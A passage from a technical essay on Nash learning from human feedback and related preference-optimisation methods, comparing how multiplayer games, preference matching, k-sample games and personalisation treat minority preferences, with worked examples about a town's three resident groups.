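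Each of these choices favours an even split, which is also the equilibrium of an equal cycle, so the experiment can't separate their effect from the game's. The same method put nearly all its probability on blue when blue was majority-preferred, so the extra exploration didn't force an even split in every case. But in an equal cycle no colour has an overall advantage, so even a weak push towards uniformity could keep the model at an even split.

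#### More opponents

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, argue that training against a single opponent captures too little of the variety in people's preferences. In their method, each of n players competes with the other n − 1:

π_i(y) at the next step ∝ [geometric mean of the opponents' π_j(y)] · exp(η · average of P(y ≻ π_j))

They prove convergence for the average policy only. In practice, the opponents are recent versions of the same model.

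Cai and Zheng (2026) point out in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* that adding opponents in this way leaves the two-player equilibrium in place. If every opponent uses the NLHF solution, a player's average win rate against them equals its win rate against any one of them. No response wins more than half the time against that policy, so the player can't gain by switching. More opponents may steady the training, but they don't make the target more diverse. Cai and Zheng add that using different models as opponents breaks the symmetry and no longer solves the original game. They propose another game (covered in the next section), in which a player wins only if its response is preferred to those of all the other players at once.

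Wu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B for three rounds with GPT-5-mini as the judge. Their method scored 57.3 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 52.3 on Arena-Hard, two tests of how well models follow instructions. INPO, the strongest earlier method, scored 56.1 and 48.0. Another version of their method, in which each player learns from a different reward model, has no convergence guarantee. Its best variant scored 59.6 on AlpacaEval. These results, like those on knowledge, mathematics and coding, measure the quality of the model's answers but not how much its answers to a given prompt vary.

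#### Training signals that cannot cycle

The main version of that experiment couldn't have tested for a mixture because its preferences came from a single reward model. Scores from one model can't produce cyclic preferences, so the equilibrium without a penalty is pure, except for ties.

The same problem affects the larger *COMAL* experiments, though less obviously. To imitate disagreement between annotators, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues averaged the Bradley–Terry predictions of two reward models, r1 and r2, with equal weight. The average can't match any single Bradley–Terry model exactly, as they note, but it still can't cycle. The average exceeds 1/2 only if the first model's prediction for y exceeds the second model's prediction for y', which requires

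r1(y) − r1(y') > r2(y') − r2(y)

Rearranging gives r1(y) + r2(y) > r1(y') + r2(y'), so the response with the higher total always wins. Two equally weighted reward models therefore produce a majority-preferred response for every prompt without ties. Three reward models can produce a cycle, as three groups of residents can.

These experiments do test whether COMAL produces a stronger model. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B for 18 rounds and replaced the reference policy every six rounds. COMAL won at least 60.2% of comparisons with each rival on Llama-3 and at least 56.8% on Qwen, as scored by the same averaged reward models that supplied the training signal.

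Zhou and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B for up to 10 epochs, using a preference model that reads both responses, so its preferences could form a cycle. The extragradient method's best checkpoint won 77.4% of comparisons with the reference policy, against 72.9% for Nash-MD. In the summarisation experiment of Munos and colleagues, Nash-MD worked best when the opponent was mostly the current model and partly the initial one. With a weight of 0.125 on the initial model, the trained model beat one trained by plain self-play 59% of the time and one trained only against the initial model 84% of the time.

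| Experiment | Source of preferences | Can they cycle? | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jackpot!* | table from a synthetic population | yes, by design | probability of each colour |
| Munos and colleagues | model that compares two responses | yes | win rates |
| Zhou and colleagues | model that compares two responses | yes | win rates |
| Wu and colleagues, main version | one reward model | no | win rates and benchmark scores |
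| *COMAL*, language models | average of two reward models | no | win rates and benchmark scores |

A win rate can't replace a measure of diversity. The equilibrium mixture ties with every response in its support, so a model that has collapsed onto one of those responses ties with a model that mixes correctly.

A more informative experiment would use an unequal cycle, such as the town with groups of 45%, 35% and 20%. Its equilibrium of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 differs from an even split, so extra exploration alone wouldn't produce it. The researchers could start from several reference policies, lower τ in steps, and estimate the proportions and the effective number of opinions from the last few checkpoints. If the game produces the mixture, the proportions should approach the equilibrium from every starting point and stay there across checkpoints.

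## Judging how much diversity the mixture preserves

Liu and colleagues present their theorem on mixed equilibria as evidence that NLHF can preserve minority preferences "without explicit regularization". But the theorem sets no minimum probability for any particular response, and it does not protect minority preferences when a majority-preferred response exists.

### What a minority gets

If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer the other, NLHF always produces the first. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a near-tie to show that NLHF can ignore almost half the population, just as RLHF without a KL penalty does.

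When the majorities cycle, each group may get something, but not in proportion to its size. In the town with groups of 45%, 35% and 20%, the mixture is 0.6 park, 0.1 housing and 0.3 market:

| Group | Share of residents | How often it gets its first choice | How often it gets its last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (park first, market last) | 45% | 60% | 30% |
| B (housing first, park last) | 35% | 10% | 60% |
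| C (market first, housing last) | 20% | 30% | 10% |

Group B is much larger than group C but gets its first choice a third as often. The mixture balances pairwise margins, and first choices affect it only through those margins.

Kim and colleagues propose a weak test of proportionality, which divides each response's probability by the share of people who rank it first. The ratio can be small, but it must be above zero for every response that someone ranks first. In the town, the ratios are 1.33 for the park, 0.29 for housing and 1.5 for the market. In the 51–49 case, the minority's ratio is zero, so NLHF fails the test.

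Kim and colleagues also list NLHF as failing monotonicity, the condition that a response's probability shouldn't fall when people rank it higher. Suppose a quarter of the town's group C (5% of residents) had ranked the market first, housing second and the park last. The mixture would then have been 0.67 park, 0.11 housing and 0.22 market. If these residents move the park up to second place, we get the town's usual rankings, and the park's probability falls to 0.6. The park now beats housing by more, which raises the market's probability and lowers the park's.

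A policy with a 50% win rate against every rival must produce any response that more than half of people rank first. Otherwise, a rival that always produced that response would win with all of those people. The win rate doesn't guarantee this for groups smaller than half.

### The case for an unbeaten policy

Defenders of NLHF can reply that it was never meant to give proportional shares. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* defines an aligned policy as one that no other policy dominates in pairwise comparison. By this definition, a policy that always gives the response 51% prefer is aligned, since any policy that sometimes gives the other response loses to it.

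The reply is fair, but proportional shares only slightly lower the win rate, which is the defenders' own measure. A policy that gives the two responses 51% and 49% of the time still wins 49.5% of comparisons with one that always gives the first. With two responses, a proportional policy always wins at least 43.75% of the time, with the minimum at a 75–25 split. In the town, a policy with shares of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 wins at least 45.75% of the time against any option.

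A harder problem is that pairwise preferences may not reveal the proportions. Kim and colleagues prove that no method using only pairwise preferences can always give each response the share of people who rank it first. These two populations show why:

| Ranking | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| park, housing, market | 60% | 20% |
| market, housing, park | 40% | – |
| housing, park, market | – | 40% |
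| market, park, housing | – | 40% |

In both populations, 60% prefer the park to housing, 60% prefer the park to the market, and 60% prefer housing to the market. But 60% of the first population rank the park first, compared with 20% of the second, and nobody in the first population ranks housing first.

Pairwise preferences do limit the possible first-choice shares. Everyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to each alternative, so its first-choice share can't exceed its lowest pairwise preference. Here, the limits are 60% for the park and 40% each for housing and the market. Kim and colleagues' method works out which first-choice shares fit the data and builds a policy that passes their weak test. An adjustable setting moves the policy towards the majority-preferred response.

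### Average satisfaction

NLHF can also be defended on the basis of people's average satisfaction. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) proved the distortion bounds described earlier, which limit how far a method's average satisfaction can fall below the best possible. The bounds grow with η, which measures how sharply people's choices depend on their satisfaction.

Gölz and colleagues also study policies that must stay within a fixed KL distance of the reference policy, and this widens the gap between the methods. For large η, the worst cases are:

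| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | about η/2 | about η/2 |
| RLHF | at least about η, at most of order η² | grows at least exponentially with η |
| Lower bound for any method using one comparison per person | about η/2 | about η/2 |

With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded even for a fixed η if developers choose the two responses in a comparison jointly rather than independently. NLHF's distortion bound holds for any reference policy, any KL limit and any way of choosing the pairs.

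This is a strong argument for NLHF over reward-based training, but it concerns the worst case and average satisfaction. Suppose 55% of people get 0.3 units of satisfaction from response y1 and none from y2, while the other 45% get 1 unit from y2 and none from y1. With η = 10, y1 wins about 52% of comparisons, so NLHF always produces it. Average satisfaction is then 0.165. Producing y2 would have given 0.45, which is 2.7 times as much, a gap within the bound of about 5. RLHF without a penalty would also choose y1, since there are only two responses.

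High average satisfaction doesn't imply fair treatment of minorities either. Suppose 51% of people get a satisfaction of 1 from y1 and 0 from y2, and the other 49% get the reverse. NLHF always produces y1, which gives the highest possible average, 0.51, but leaves 49% of people with 0. A policy that produces each response in proportion to its support averages 0.5002.

### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues set a stricter standard of diversity. They consider it unwise to ignore the minority completely when 51% of labellers prefer one response, and propose that the policy should match a target distribution. When the Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences exactly, the target is

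π*(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y')), summed over all responses y'

For two responses, preference matching sets each response's target probability to the share of people who prefer it, so a 51–49 split gives probabilities of 51% and 49%. If people rank responses according to the Luce model, each response's target probability is the share of people who rank it first.

Maximising the expected reward plus the policy's entropy gives exactly π*, so reward-based training can reach this target. Xiao and colleagues modify the penalty in RLHF in a similar way.

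Preference matching has two weaknesses. It weights each wording of an opinion separately, so an opinion can gain weight just by having more wordings. If the response that 51% prefer comes in three equally good wordings, each gets as much weight as the original, and that opinion's total rises from 51% to 76%. The target is also undefined when majorities cycle, because Bradley–Terry rewards can't represent a cycle. Preference matching therefore has a definite target only in cases where ordinary NLHF, apart from ties, produces a single response. Shi and colleagues list defining a suitable target for general preferences as an open problem.

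### Why changing the payoff doesn't achieve it

Since the plain share leads to a single response under the Bradley–Terry model, Shi and colleagues ask whether some other payoff could make π* the Nash solution. They consider payoffs that meet two conditions:

- A response against itself earns a constant C, which doesn't depend on the target or on the number of responses n.
- A response y against a different response y' earns f(π*(y)/π*(y')), where f is a smooth function that also doesn't depend on the target or on n.

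Under the Bradley–Terry model, the ratio π*(y)/π*(y') equals the odds that a person prefers y to y', so any smooth function of the pairwise preference fits these conditions. The conditions reflect what a developer can learn from comparisons, which is the ratios. Computing the probabilities themselves requires a sum over all n possible responses, and for a language model n is enormous and unknown.

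Shi and colleagues prove that no such payoff makes every possible target the game's only Nash solution. The proof runs as follows:

1. If the target is the only solution and uses every response, it must earn the same payoff against each response the opponent could give. Otherwise there would be too few equations to determine the policy, and other solutions would exist.
2. Move a little of the target's probability from one response to another. The payoffs must stay equal, which forces x·f(x) to have a constant slope. So f(x) = a + b/x for some constants a and b.
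3. Putting this formula back into the requirement of equal payoffs gives a = C + (n − 1)b.
4. Since a, b and C can't depend on n, b must be zero. Every payoff in the game is then C, so every policy is a solution and the target isn't the only one.

Step 2 uses derivatives, and Shi and colleagues leave open whether a payoff that is merely continuous could work. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* also states the result only for smooth payoffs. A small change to the proof covers the continuous case. Fix the target probabilities p and q of two responses, and let two other responses have probabilities u and v with a fixed total. Let H(x) = x·[f(x/p) − f(x/q)]. Equal payoffs require H(u) + H(v) to depend only on u + v, and since H is continuous, it must be a straight line. So f(x) = a + b/x + c·log x, and equal payoffs then force c = 0, which leads to the same contradiction.

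#### A payoff that uses the number of responses

The contradiction disappears if the payoff can depend on n. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a response y earns n − 1 against itself and −π*(y')/π*(y) against a different response y'.

To check it, suppose the first player uses the target and the opponent always gives y'. The first player gives each other response y with probability π*(y) and loses π*(y')/π*(y) when it does, so y contributes −π*(y') to the expected payoff. The n − 1 other responses contribute −(n − 1)π*(y'), and matching the opponent contributes +(n − 1)π*(y'). The total is zero whichever response the opponent gives. More responses mean more losses to offset, so the payoff for a match has to grow with n.

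However, this payoff no longer rewards giving the preferred response. In the 51–49 case, matching the opponent's response earns 1, the majority's response earns −0.96 against the minority's, and the minority's response earns −1.04 against the majority's. Beating the opponent is worse than matching it, so the first player mainly tries to guess the opponent's response and give the same one.

A developer who samples 16 candidates for a prompt knows that n is 16 and could use this payoff on the sample. But under the Bradley–Terry model, applying the softmax function to the fitted rewards gives the same target without solving a game.

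Shi and colleagues' theorem also leaves out KL penalties. With an even reference policy and τ = 0.25, the penalised NLHF equilibrium is about 51–49 for a 51–49 preference split, but 77–23 for an 80–20 split.

### Letting users choose from several samples

Cai and Zheng change the setup so that the model independently draws k responses to each prompt from its policy and the user picks a favourite. They measure how often a random user prefers the best of these k responses to a single response from a rival model.

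Extra samples can be useless with NLHF. In the 51–49 case, all k samples are the same response, so a rival that always gives the other one wins 49% of the time, however large k is.

Cai and Zheng train a policy for a game with k + 1 players. Each player gives one response, and a player wins only if the user prefers its response to all the others. The game has an equilibrium in which every player uses the same policy, and k samples from this policy win at least k/(k + 1) of the time against any rival. This guarantees a win rate of at least 67% with two samples and 90% with nine.

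If k + 1 responses come from the same policy, each is equally likely to be the user's favourite, so any one of them beats the other k at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. At equilibrium, no other response would do better against k draws from the policy, so a rival's single response also wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time.

No method can guarantee more in general, because if a user is equally likely to favour any of k + 1 responses and the model shows k of them, there is a 1/(k + 1) chance that the favourite is the one left out.

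The guarantee protects smaller groups as k, the number of samples, grows. If more than 1/(k + 1) of people rank a response first, the samples must sometimes include it. For example, if 49% of people rank a response first and there are two samples, the samples must include that response at least 32% of the time. Otherwise, a rival that always gives that response would win too often, because everyone in the group prefers the rival whenever the samples leave the response out.

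#### Two samples and a 51–49 split

For k = 2 there are three players. Suppose the policy gives the majority's response with probability q. In Cai and Zheng's model of users with strict rankings, a response can't beat a copy of itself. A player who gives the majority's response therefore wins only if both opponents give the minority's response and the user belongs to the majority, so that player wins with probability 0.51(1 − q)². A player who gives the minority's response wins with probability 0.49q². These probabilities are equal at equilibrium, so q = 0.505 and the policy splits 50.5–49.5.

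This result depends on how the game scores copies. When a user's favourite appears both among the model's samples and as the rival's response, Cai and Zheng count it as a full win for the model. With k = 1, the same rule makes the two-player solution a 51–49 mixture. Ordinary NLHF counts a copy as half a win, and its solution always gives the majority's response. Cai and Zheng's example of NLHF's failure uses this second solution, which is correct only under the half-win rule.

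Under a second rule, users choose at random, with probabilities that depend on their rewards for the responses. Identical copies are then equally likely to be chosen. If users almost always pick their favourite under this rule, the three-player solution for a 51–49 split is 53–47. The guarantee of 67% holds under both rules.

The choice of rule matters more when the split is less even. At 90–10, the full-win rule gives the minority's response 25% of the probability, while equal sharing gives it none. With two possible responses, two samples and equal sharing, a response gets all the probability if at least two thirds of people prefer it.

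It also matters in the town. The next table shows how often two samples would include each group's first choice:

| Policy | Park, housing, market | Group A (45%) | Group B (35%) | Group C (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLHF | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 84% | 19% | 51% |
| Three players, full win for copies | 0.42, 0.34, 0.24 | 66% | 57% | 42% |
| Three players, copies share the win | 0.58, 0.20, 0.22 | 82% | 37% | 39% |
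| Proportional to group size | 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 | 70% | 58% | 36% |

Group B does better under both versions of the new game than under NLHF, but only the full-win version comes close to proportional shares. That closeness is partly a coincidence, because the game rewards covering people's favourites, not matching how many people hold each one. With two responses, the full-win policy approaches an even split as the number of samples k grows, however many people prefer each response. For example, if 90% of people prefer one response and 10% the other, the policy with nine samples is 56–44.

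Training is also harder. Cai and Zheng note that no general theorem guarantees that self-play converges to an equilibrium when there are more than two players. They prove the k/(k + 1) guarantee, up to a shrinking error, for a system that stores its past policies, picks one at random for each request and draws all k samples from it. This system needs the same storage as averaging checkpoints in NLHF.

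### Presenting several views in one response

Drawing two independent samples is an inefficient way to show people both views. With the 50.5–49.5 policy, the two samples are identical about half the time, so about a quarter of users don't see the response they prefer. A single response that sets out both views would show both to every user.

The preference game won't necessarily select a response that combines both views. Suppose everyone ranks their own side first, the combined answer second and the other side last. In the 51–49 case, the majority's response beats the combined answer 51–49, so NLHF still gives only the majority's view. RLHF does the same if annotators compare all pairs equally often, because the majority's response also has the highest average pairwise preference.

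If everyone in the town ranks the combined answer second, it beats the park with 55% support, housing with 65% and the market with 80%, so it is majority-preferred. In general, an answer that everyone ranks second wins whenever every other response is the first choice of less than half the population. A developer who wants balanced answers on closely divided questions therefore can't rely on the equilibrium to produce them and has to ask for them directly, for example in the instructions to annotators.

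Unlike a mixture, a combined answer also gets longer with each view it includes, requires someone to choose those views, and doesn't suit requests for a single thing, such as a short story or a decision about what to build.

### Separate policies for different users

A developer can instead train several policies and give each user the one that fits. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that cluster annotators by demographics or by their past choices and fit a reward model to each cluster. Other methods estimate an individual user's preferences from a few comparisons.

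If the developer can tell which side each user is on, everyone in the 51–49 case gets the response they prefer. Even if identification is right only 70% of the time for both groups, 70% of users get their preferred response, compared with 51% under NLHF. But Kim and colleagues point out that many such methods need group labels, which developers often don't have. Halpern and colleagues describe an alternative that avoids sorting annotators into groups. It fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the overall pairwise preferences. The developer can then show one answer from each model or draw a model at random.

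Minorities within each cluster face the same problem, because a policy trained with NLHF for that cluster gives the cluster's majority-preferred response whenever there is one. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce the views they already hold. In the town, a resident who wants a park would hear only about parks under personalisation, whereas the mixture would recommend something else 40% of the time.
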